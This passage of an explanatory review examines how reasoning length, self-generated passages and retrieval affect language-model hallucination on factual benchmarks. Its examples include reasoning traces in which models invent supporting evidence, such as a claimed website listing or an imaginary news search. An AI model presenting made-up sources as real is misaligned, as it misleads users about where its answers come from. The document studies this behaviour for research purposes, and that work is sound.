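To find out where the new errors came from, the researchers compared each model's answers to the same question at two lengths of reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions the model had declined at low effort, and the other 5% replaced right answers. Since the hallucination rate rose by 25 points, at least 24 of every 100 questions must have gone from "I don't know" to a wrong answer. On the other two tests, more than 85% of the new errors were on questions the model had declined at low effort.

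The 95% figure covers only new errors, so it doesn't show how often gpt-oss-20b got a newly attempted question right. The accuracy results suggest it rarely did, because turning many abstentions into right answers would have raised its accuracy.

The published figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how many of the additional answers it gave after longer reasoning were right. At low effort, it answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 14.9% wrongly. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines right answers (c), wrong answers (i) and abstentions (n) as 2c/(2c + 2i + n). GPT-5's F-score stayed at about 52% even when it wrote ten times as many reasoning tokens. If the hallucination rate rose by nine points while the F-score stayed the same, accuracy probably rose by two or three points, so only about one in four or five of the additional answers was right.

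The F-score hides this because it penalizes guessing lightly. Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability p of being right adds, on average, 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The score therefore rises whenever p is more than half the current score. For a model at 52%, any guess with better than a 26% chance of being right raises the score on average. OpenAI's researchers described a more severe form of this problem in scoreboards based on accuracy, where any guess can raise the score.

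The two models that improved did so mostly by declining more often, and gave hardly any more correct answers. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering wrongly at high effort, it declined 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the share declined was 88.8%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES. When its budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the wrong answers it stopped giving were replaced by correct ones. One question asks who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model worked out that she would have been born in 1958, stopped there, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it went on to work out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The model could already recall the prime ministers' dates and needed the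 extra tokens only to finish the calculation.

### Spending the same effort on several attempts

Extra computation doesn't always make a model answer more often. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. This lowered the hallucination rate of all five, by about eight points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy again barely changed for most of them.

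Most of this improvement also came from abstention. On SimpleQA, when the vote removed one of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, it produced "I don't know" in 73.9% of cases and the right answer in 26.1%. For Qwen3-8B, 96.7% of the removed wrong answers became abstentions. This is plausibly because guesses tend to vary between attempts while "I don't know" stays the same, so it can win the vote even if the model writes it in a minority of attempts. In a single long chain of thought, by contrast, the model rereads its earlier guess and can build on it.

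The instruction to answer only when sure also had a large effect. In a separate run without it, Qwen3-8B answered more than 90% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 70%. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce these rates. A model that already answers almost every question has few abstentions that longer reasoning could turn into errors, so tests whose prompts don't give models the option to abstain can miss much of this effect.

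### How a guess can turn into a confident answer

gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning suggests why it answered more questions. One question was when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain, and declined to answer.

At high effort, the model began with the same kind of guessing, trying 2008 and 2004 before it wrote that the award came "maybe in 2005". It then wrote a sentence announcing the 2005 award, as if from memory. Next, it supposed that the scientist's CV might mention 2005, and later it stated that AAAI's own website listed him under that year, although it had written near the start that it had no internet access. By the end, it wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

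The model had also written that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001. This false claim ruled out the right answer when the search had barely begun.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. The mechanism in a model may be simpler, with each mention of 2005 making another more likely, much as a title under "All Books" is more likely to reappear in the final answer. The apparent evidence comes from the same weights as the guess, so it can't confirm the guess.

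In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the amount of the bond on which Jeffrey Epstein left a Florida jail in July 2006, which was $3,000. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it declined to answer. With 512, the summary of its reasoning describes an imaginary search that found a figure of $2 million in CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents.

One FRAMES question is about the villain of a video game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* came out in 2022, but gpt-oss-20b dated it to 2024 at both low and high reasoning effort. At low effort, the model then failed to settle on an earlier game and declined to answer. At high effort, it picked a game from 2014 and named the villain as "The Ark", an alien ship that it appears to have invented. It supported this answer with passages that it attributed to Wikipedia and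 a fan site. The model used the extra reasoning to elaborate on the wrong game and never corrected the date.

These examples are weak evidence of how often such reasoning causes errors, because the researchers picked them for ending badly and most come from one fairly small model. Nobody deleted the invented details to see whether the model would then decline to answer.

Zhao and colleagues recorded where gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared in its reasoning. On SimpleQA, they appeared 45.7% of the way through at low reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figure fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that longer reasoning introduces false answers earlier and then reinforces them.

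However, this measurement is relative to the length of the reasoning, which grew more than eightfold on SimpleQA. If a typical low-effort chain has 100 tokens, the wrong answer first appears after about 46. In a chain eight times as long, it first appears 17.2% of the way through, or after about 138 tokens. In absolute terms, then, the model seems to have reached its wrong answers later at high effort, and it also wrote more text after them.

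The two sets of wrong answers also come from different questions, because the high-effort set includes many questions that the model declined to answer at low effort. The measurement leaves out right answers, too. A model may repeat a correct date just as often before giving it, and repetition would then be a normal part of long reasoning, not a cause of error. To settle this, researchers would need to compare reasoning chains that led to right and wrong answers on equally hard questions.

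### Switching reasoning on and making it longer

Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts, but they compared answers with and without reasoning. The main experiments by Zhao and colleagues compared some reasoning with more, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the first kind of comparison, on six models that can work with little or no reasoning. The table shows how the models' SimpleQA results changed, in per cent, when the researchers switched reasoning on at a low setting. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

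| Model | Right | Wrong | Answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 44.6 → 56.3 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 97.4 → 62.7 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 41.7 → 70.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 60.5 → 72.2 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 80.9 → 33.3 | 95 → 90 |
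| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 52.6 → 36.5 | 92 → 91 |

Switching reasoning on raised accuracy in four of the six models and doubled GPT-5's accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate with reasoning on.

Hallucination rates rose for some models and fell for others, and the last two columns help explain why. GPT-5 answered more questions and still made fewer errors, so its recall must have improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as unreliable as before when it answered, but it answered far more often, and its hallucination rate rose by 19 points. The Qwen3 models gave very few correct answers in either mode, and their hallucination rates fell because they declined more questions.

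A model's answers can become more reliable while its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, goes up. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning answered only 25% of the questions and got 42% of those answers wrong. With reasoning on, it answered 80% and got 19% of those wrong. Because it answered more questions, its hallucination rate rose from 10.4% to 15.4%, while its accuracy across all questions rose from 14.6% to 64.9%.

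The Claude Sonnet 4 comparison is less controlled than the others because only the prompt used with reasoning on included an instruction to use the entire token budget. This change in wording may account for some of the difference in results.

GPT-5 mini answered 82% of SimpleQA questions wrongly with minimal reasoning, 41% with about 300 tokens of reasoning, and at least 56% with about 3,300 tokens. A little reasoning apparently helped the model notice which questions it couldn't answer, but much more made it less cautious. Extra computation also seems to help recall only up to a point. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with meaningless filler, its results on SimpleQA-Verified improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse.

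The studies also differ in how they measure success. Gekhman and colleagues mainly used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer to some question from 1% to 5% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, pass@20 rises from 18% to 64%, a large gain in recall. But a person who asks once will still get a wrong answer 95% of the time if the model answers. If the model used to decline the question and now attempts it, that person is worse off.

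### OpenAI's tests on questions about people

Concern about false answers from reasoning models became widespread in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. In the system card, a report on safety tests published with the models, OpenAI (2025) compared them with the earlier reasoning model o1 on tests that included PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. The table gives the PersonQA results in per cent. The last two columns assume that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, which the card doesn't state, although the figures are consistent with it.

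| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 80 |

On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was about twice o1's, but o3 also got more answers right. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. On the assumption above, o3 answered 29 more questions in every 100 than o1 did, which added 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. More than half of the additional answers were therefore wrong, compared with a quarter of o1's. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 already answered nine questions in ten, which left less room for o3 to answer more.

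o4-mini had a different problem. It got fewer answers right than o1 on both tests, which OpenAI puts down to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

OpenAI didn't vary the length of reasoning, so these results don't show that more reasoning causes more hallucination, though they are often cited as evidence that it does. o1 and o3 were also trained differently, and OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. Outsiders can't easily investigate the cause themselves. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that PersonQA is internal to OpenAI and that he could find no further details of it. He also doubted that the change from 16% to 33% deserved the dozens of headlines it might produce.

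### Closed-book results in late 2026

Models have become much better at closed-book questions since then. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, with difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models may decline to answer, and their net score is the percentage of questions they get right minus the percentage they get wrong, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

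In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. This version, from October 2026, drops questions that most models had come to answer correctly.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't right, including abstentions and partial answers. It measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a correct one, not the share of all questions it answers wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. If a is its accuracy, its net score of 54 means that a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 0.59. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 68%, so a net score of 46 means that it answered 22% of all the questions wrongly. The table gives the results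 as approximate percentages of all questions.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Error rate among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in the test, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about nine more correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more incorrectly. Its results are preferable only to someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Some of Fable 5.1's answers may have come from a different Claude model, because Anthropic's safeguards can pass some questions to one and the test left this feature on.

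Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate by this definition, at 4%. It wasn't among the top three for net score, which implies that its accuracy was below about 49% and that it left roughly half the questions unanswered or partly answered. Keeping false answers very rare still seems to mean losing many correct ones.

In Anthropic's own tests on the public AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The *System Card* (2026), which covers both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 57. That is slightly lower than Mythos 5's score, but within the margin of error. Since the score barely changed, the additional answers must have been right only about half the time. The change resembles the one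 from o1 to o3, but at a much higher level of knowledge. Anthropic released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

Anthropic's score of 57 and Artificial Analysis's score of 46 aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic ran the model without Fable's safeguards and before version 1.1 of the test existed.

None of these comparisons isolates the length of reasoning, and the leading results provide little evidence about it. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at "xhigh", which allows more reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 66% at "xhigh" and 67% at "max", and on version 1.1 it was 67% and 68%. At these settings, more reasoning changes the results by about one point, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy levels off. It could still affect how often the models answer without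 changing the net score, because an extra right answer and an extra wrong one cancel out. The models in the 14-model study became less cautious mainly between low and high effort, but the scores above compare only settings near the top of the range.

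## Self-generated text compared with outside sources

Beyond a certain point, longer reasoning adds few correct answers to closed-book questions, and Zhao and colleagues prove that reasoning can add only so much without an outside source. A search engine or database can raise that limit, but it also introduces its own errors.

### The limit on what a model can add

Let c be a question with m possible answers, and let A be the correct one. The proof assumes that A is equally likely to be any of the m answers and that other facts give no clue to it, as with the birthdays of unrelated people. Training produces a model p̂, which then stays fixed. Without an outside source, a method can only send prompts to this model and use what it writes. Let T_k be the transcript of k such prompts and responses, and let R̂ be the final output the method derives from it. The transcript contains the "All Books"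 list in list-then-filter prompting and the chain of thought in a reasoning model.

These quantities form a chain:

A → p̂ → T_k → R̂

The correct answer can affect the model through the training data. After training, each prompt depends only on the question and the earlier exchanges, and each response depends only on the model and the prompt. The transcript therefore can't contain any information about the correct answer that isn't already in the model, and the output can't contain any that isn't in the transcript.

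Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Learning which half of the possible answers contains the right one is worth one bit. For the chain above, a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T_k | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c),

where "| c" means "given the question". Fano's inequality turns this ceiling into a minimum error rate:

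Pr[R̂ ≠ A | c] ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m.

The left side is the probability that the output isn't the correct answer, so abstentions count as errors. With logarithms to base 2, the information is in bits and log 2 equals 1.

Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers and the model has one bit of information about which is right. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/9.97, or about 80%, however long the model reasons and however many attempts it makes. At most 20% of its responses can be right, so if it answers 70% of such questions, at least 50% of all its responses must be wrong answers.

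The true error rate may be much higher than this minimum. If the one bit rules out half of the answers, 500 remain, and a guess has a 1 in 500 chance of being right. The minimum is lower because Fano's inequality must also hold in more favorable cases, such as a model that can answer a few questions with certainty and has no information about the rest.

The result depends on the 1,000 answers being equally likely. If one of them has a 90% chance of being right, a model can guess it and usually succeed without knowing anything about the particular case. Zhao and colleagues give a more general bound that allows for unequal probabilities, but it rules out nothing in this example. They don't estimate how many bits any real model holds about a real question, so the theorem can't predict which questions a model will get wrong.

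### Stored facts and missing facts

The limit depends on everything the model has stored, and a direct answer may use only a small part of that. Reasoning can therefore recover stored facts that a model fails to recall directly, as Calderon and colleagues found, without exceeding the limit. Zhao and colleagues call these cases compute-limited, because the model has the information but needs more computation to use it. In information-limited cases, the model has little or no relevant information.

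Many questions require both knowledge and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as A = f(c, K), where K is the background knowledge and f is the reasoning that turns it into an answer. For the Toni Morrison request, K is her titles and their dates, and f is the selection of those from 1970 to 1980. More reasoning can improve the selection and may help the model recall a title that a direct answer would have missed, but it can't supply a date the model never learned.

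Questions about what one person did on a particular day are usually information-limited. In a test reported in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote accounts of the same 60 days in a real person's life without any source text. The models had almost nothing to recall, and raters couldn't corroborate any scene in the 120 accounts. The raters worked from excerpts of the person's records, so a few scenes may have been true.

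An outside source, O, changes the chain to A → (p̂, O) → T_k → R̂ and the ceiling to I(A; (p̂, O) | c). Adding a source can't lower this ceiling, and raises it whenever the source contains information about the answer that the model lacks. This is how the supplied list in *KITAB* could nearly eliminate irrelevant titles. A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a better answer, though, because the model may still fail to use the source, misinterpret it or repeat its errors.

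### The same model with and without search

Zhao and colleagues tested the difference on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film. The only clues are that a 2023 article analyses the film's allegorical theme and that someone with the same name as the article's author once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal. GPT-5 mini answered the questions both with a search tool and from memory, using different amounts of reasoning.

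With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy stayed the same and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 points.

When it could search, the model answered 58% of the questions with less reasoning and 61% with more, while the error rate among its answers fell from 29% to 13%. The improvement therefore didn't come from declining more often, which some models did in the closed-book experiments.

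Part of the gain probably came from running more searches, so this test doesn't show how much a model benefits from thinking longer about the same documents. The questions also favour search, and the gap would probably be smaller for well-known facts. Still, with the same model and questions, extra reasoning had opposite effects on the hallucination rate depending on whether the model could search.

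### Looking things up between steps of reasoning

An older experiment looked more closely at the errors. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, comparing chain of thought with a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. In the second method, the model could request the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

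The researchers took about 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method and labelled them by hand. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that had each problem.

| Cause of failure | Chain of thought | Reasoning with lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56 | 0 |
| Faulty reasoning, including loops | 16 | 47 |
| Search found nothing useful | – | 23 |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 28 | 29 |

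Lookups eliminated fabrication as a cause of failure in this sample, but overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 27.4% compared with 29.4% for chain of thought. Combining the two sets of figures suggests that other errors cancelled out the gain. Out of every 100 questions, fabrication caused about 40 wrong answers with chain of thought and none with lookups, but lookups added about 23 reasoning failures and 17 failed searches. In one common failure, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and searches.

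Correct answers can also rest on invented facts or reasoning, which accuracy scores don't measure. This was true of 14% of the correct answers from chain of thought, compared with 6% of those with lookups. Such fabrication matters to readers who want to rely on the explanation as well as the answer.

Combining the model's memory with lookups gave the best scores. In one version, the model looked things up first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, fell back on a vote among 21 chains of thought. This version scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 33.4% for the vote alone.

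These results, including the high rates of loops and failed searches, are a weak guide to current models because PaLM learned to use the tool from six examples in its prompt, and the tool returned only a few sentences at a time. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later found that ReAct's success on planning tasks came from examples that closely resembled the test problems, not from alternating between reasoning and acting. That critique doesn't cover the question-answering errors in the table.

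### When a model reads both kinds of passage

Some systems give the model both a retrieved passage and a generated one, so that each might supply information the other lacks. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the two passages disagree.

The researchers took questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and prepared two passages for each, the top search result from Wikipedia and a background passage that a language model wrote from memory. They limited the length of the generated passages so that both kinds had about the same average length. The model then answered each question twice, using one passage at a time. The researchers kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one answer was right. Finally, the model answered the remaining questions using both passages, given in random order.

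The table shows the percentage of right answers in this last step. In each row, the same model wrote the generated passages and answered the questions.

| Model | Natural Questions, only generated passage right | Natural Questions, only retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, only generated passage right | TriviaQA, only retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91 | 18 | 95 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 | 15 | 94 | 19 |
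| Llama 2 13B | 90 | 19 | 92 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71 | 22 | 81 | 22 |

For each model, the test included only questions it had answered correctly from the right passage alone. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's accuracy therefore fell from 100% to 18% when it read a correct retrieved passage together with a false passage it had written.

GPT-4's generated passage was the right one in 1,120 of its 1,883 conflicts on Natural Questions, so always trusting that passage would have been correct 59% of the time. When given both passages, GPT-4 was correct about 61% of the time. It had some reason to favour its own text, but its answers were almost no more accurate than if it had always trusted the generated passage.

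These conflicts arose in a minority of questions, about 15% of Natural Questions for GPT-4, and the results don't cover questions on which the two passages agree.

### Why generated passages win

One possible explanation is that models favor text that matches their closed-book answers, the ones they give without any passage. To test this, Tan and colleagues looked only at questions where the model's closed-book answer differed from the answers in both the generated and the retrieved passage. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time and the retrieved passage's answer 13% of the time. It hardly ever gave its closed-book answer.

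This doesn't fully rule out the influence of memory. A closed-book answer shows only the model's most probable answer, and the answer in its generated passage may have been almost as probable. However, the models also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

Tan and colleagues found better support for two other explanations. One is that generated passages resemble the question more closely, often repeating its wording, which makes the answer easy to spot. On the TriviaQA questions where only the retrieved passage was right, word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The preference for generated text was stronger where the gap in similarity was wider.

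Generated passages are also complete, whereas search systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length. When the researchers had the models write longer passages and then cut these to the length of the retrieved ones, the models' preference for their own passages weakened. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 had followed its own passage about seven times as often as the retrieved one, but this fell to about three times as often with the cut passages. Cutting at the end of a sentence instead of in the middle made little difference, so the preference seems to depend on whether the passage covers its subject fully.

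### Tests on newer models

In *Align Documents to Questions*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) reran the conflict test with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When only the retrieved passage was right, the models answered 19.4% and 16.1% of the questions correctly, much as the older models had. When a language model first rewrote the retrieved text to address the question directly, accuracy rose to 77.4% and 72.6%.

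This supports the idea that presentation matters, but the rewriting changed more than the style. The rewriting model saw the question and could pick out the relevant facts, so part of the gain may have come from this selection. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are also small models from 2024, so the leading models of late 2026 might behave differently.

On ordinary questions, retrieved and generated text produced much closer scores. Averaged over four question sets, Llama 3 8B scored 40.6% with retrieved documents, 40.3% with generated ones and 41.8% with both. But the retrieved text didn't support 33.7% of the claims in the generated documents. Some of those claims may be true, since a few passages can't cover everything.

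Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, reached a different conclusion about style. They gave four models the same retrieved documents in 14 forms, including summaries, paraphrases and lists of facts, some written by language models. The models' accuracy depended mainly on whether the new version still contained the answer. When it did, the wording made little difference, and the models showed no preference for versions written by a language model.

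The two results are compatible, because Ross and colleagues didn't give a model two passages with conflicting answers. A plain or awkward passage may be good enough on its own, but a model may still favor a more direct one when given both. The disagreement predates these studies. Ross and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues (2025) found no preference for self-generated text in fact-based question answering, where the accuracy of the passages mattered more than who wrote them.

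It is also unclear whether models favour their own text in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text, but detected no extra preference for their own.

Even without a preference for its own style, a model may be especially vulnerable to its own mistakes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how likely 12 models thought various answers were, then showed them a proposed answer from a tool or a user. They describe the effect with the formula

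log [p(v)/p(y)] = (1 + a) · log [q(v)/q(y)] + φ.

Here v is the proposed answer, y is a rival answer, and q and p are the model's probabilities before and after it reads the proposal. The term φ is the boost that the proposal gives to v, and 1 + a is the weight that the model gives to its earlier probabilities. A perfectly rational reader would use a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their earlier probabilities.

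For example, suppose the weight is 0.5 and the boost multiplies the odds by 10. If the model originally gave a wrong answer a tenth of the right answer's probability, the wrong answer becomes about three times as likely as the right one. If it gave the wrong answer a thousandth of that probability, the wrong answer becomes only about a third as likely as the right one, so the model will probably still reject it. As this predicts, the models accepted their own typical errors more readily than errors that were not typical of them.

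This is a particular problem for self-retrieval, because the books a model invents tend to be ones it already rates as plausible. However, Kawada and Kellis studied reasoning problems in subjects such as arithmetic, physics and genetics, with proposals that came from outside the model, so applying their findings to lists of books is an inference.

### When the outside source is the problem

Retrieved passages can cause a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *TrustMargin*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the top 20 Wikipedia passages from a keyword search. The share of exactly right answers rose from 24.9% to 27.3% on one set of questions that require several facts, but fell from 33.7% to 30.2% on another, partly because the passages overrode answers the model got right without them.

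The two approaches failed on different questions. Xu and colleagues used the model's probabilities to choose between the closed-book and retrieval-based answers to each question, and got 32.7% and 36.1% right on the two sets. Both scores are higher than either approach achieved alone.

Sometimes the search finds a relevant document that lacks the answer. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier on such documents. In one example, the text gives the shares of commuters in Dallas who carpooled and used public transport in 2015, but the question is about 2009, so the correct response is "unknown". In other tests, two documents gave different answers and the model had to report the conflict. Although the prompts included these responses as options, even strong models often failed, and larger ones weren't consistently better.

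*FaithEval* also includes documents with false claims, such as that wood is magnetic, and counts an answer as correct if it follows the document. This scoring makes sense for testing whether a model follows its source. But a high score on this part should concern someone who wants true answers, because the same behaviour would lead the model to repeat false claims from a web page.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a model basing answers on a joke in a forum thread and on a satirical article, although it could have answered correctly without them. On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, it gave a wrong answer 20% of the time when given a wrong document. This rose to 70% with AdaCAD, a method for handling conflicts between documents and the model's memory.

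The paper argues that no fixed rule for choosing between documents and memory can be right everywhere, because the best choice depends partly on how often the documents are correct. If 95% of them are, as might be true of a well-kept catalogue, a model should usually follow them over its memory, but if only half are, it should change its answer only when the evidence is much better.

*When to Trust Context* (2025) found that models followed false documents more often when they were unsure of the answer and less often when they knew the subject well. Wrong documents therefore mislead models most often on obscure subjects, where models also most need outside help.

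How well a false passage is written also affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In a later experiment with fluent passages written to support the false answer, models changed their answers about 96% of the time. Replacing only the name may leave other details that contradict it, whereas a passage written to support the false answer is consistent throughout.

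A model may use an answer it can recognise as wrong. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. They tested separately whether a model could spot a wrong proposed answer and whether it would use that answer. On logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Telling a model to verify its sources may therefore achieve little if the result of the check doesn't affect the answer.

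The retrieved text may also have been written by a language model. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), all five of the tested search models ranked passages generated by Qwen3-32B above human-written ones in nearly every comparison. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) traces this preference to training data. The search model Contriever strongly favoured human-written passages after training on human text and favoured generated ones after training on generated text. As more generated text appears on the web, a search may return another model's fabrications, which the reader will have no independent way to check.

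### Using invented text only to search

A generated passage can help even if its facts are wrong, as long as the model doesn't answer from it. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), a method that uses the passage only as a search query.

Many search systems convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for documents whose vectors are close to that of the query. This can work poorly because a short question doesn't look much like the passage that answers it. HyDE therefore starts by asking a language model to write a paragraph that answers the question. In the full version, the model writes N such paragraphs, and the system averages their vectors with that of the question:

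v = [f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)] / (N + 1).

Here q is the question, d₁ to d_N are the generated paragraphs, and f converts a text into a vector. The system then returns the real documents closest to v.

If someone asks when Toni Morrison's novel *Sula* came out, the model might write a paragraph with the wrong year, 1976. The paragraph would still resemble real articles about *Sula*, so the search would probably find one with the correct year, 1973. Gao and colleagues argue that the search vector is too compressed to keep many of the invented details. The software must then discard the generated paragraph, because giving a model both texts would create the kind of conflict that GPT-4 handled so badly.

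Gao and colleagues tested HyDE with InstructGPT and Contriever. They used nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. On two sets of web searches, HyDE raised the score from 44.5 to 61.3 and from 42.1 to 57.9. An ordinary keyword search scored 50.6 and 48.0. These scores don't measure the accuracy of answers based on the search results.

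The quality of the generated text still matters. On the first set of searches, the score was 61.3 when InstructGPT wrote the paragraphs and 48.9 when a much smaller model, with 11 billion parameters, wrote them. HyDE was also less useful when the search model had already been trained on examples of relevant documents. In that case, InstructGPT's paragraphs raised the score from 62.1 to 67.4, but the smaller model's paragraphs lowered it to 60.2.

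Errors in the generated paragraph can therefore still lead the search to the wrong documents. A wrong date may not matter much, but if the model confuses two people with the same name, the system may return articles about the wrong one. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) proposes having the language model give feedback on real documents so that the search doesn't have to depend on invented ones.

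## Ways to reduce invention when a model works from memory

HyDE can safely discard an invented passage after searching with it, because real documents replace it. A model working only from memory has no documents to replace its false items, so researchers have tried other ways to catch or prevent them. They have had models question their own drafts, compared several drafts, blocked any output that isn't in a fixed collection, and changed the training. These methods remove false items, but some also remove true ones, and researchers have often measured only accuracy.

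### Checking each item with its own question

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model check its own draft without any outside source. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to test the claims in it, answered those questions, and then wrote a final answer using the results.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" gives an example in which ChatGPT drafts a list of politicians born in New York that includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. Asked separately where each was born, it answers Chicago and Boston, which rules both out. The model could recall the birthplaces but hadn't used them when it wrote the list.

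The main experiments tested Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, on two sets of list questions. The first had 56 questions built from Wikidata, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", and the second had 55 built from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The table gives the average number of right and wrong items per question.

| Method | Wikidata, right | Wikidata, wrong | Categories, right | Categories, wrong |
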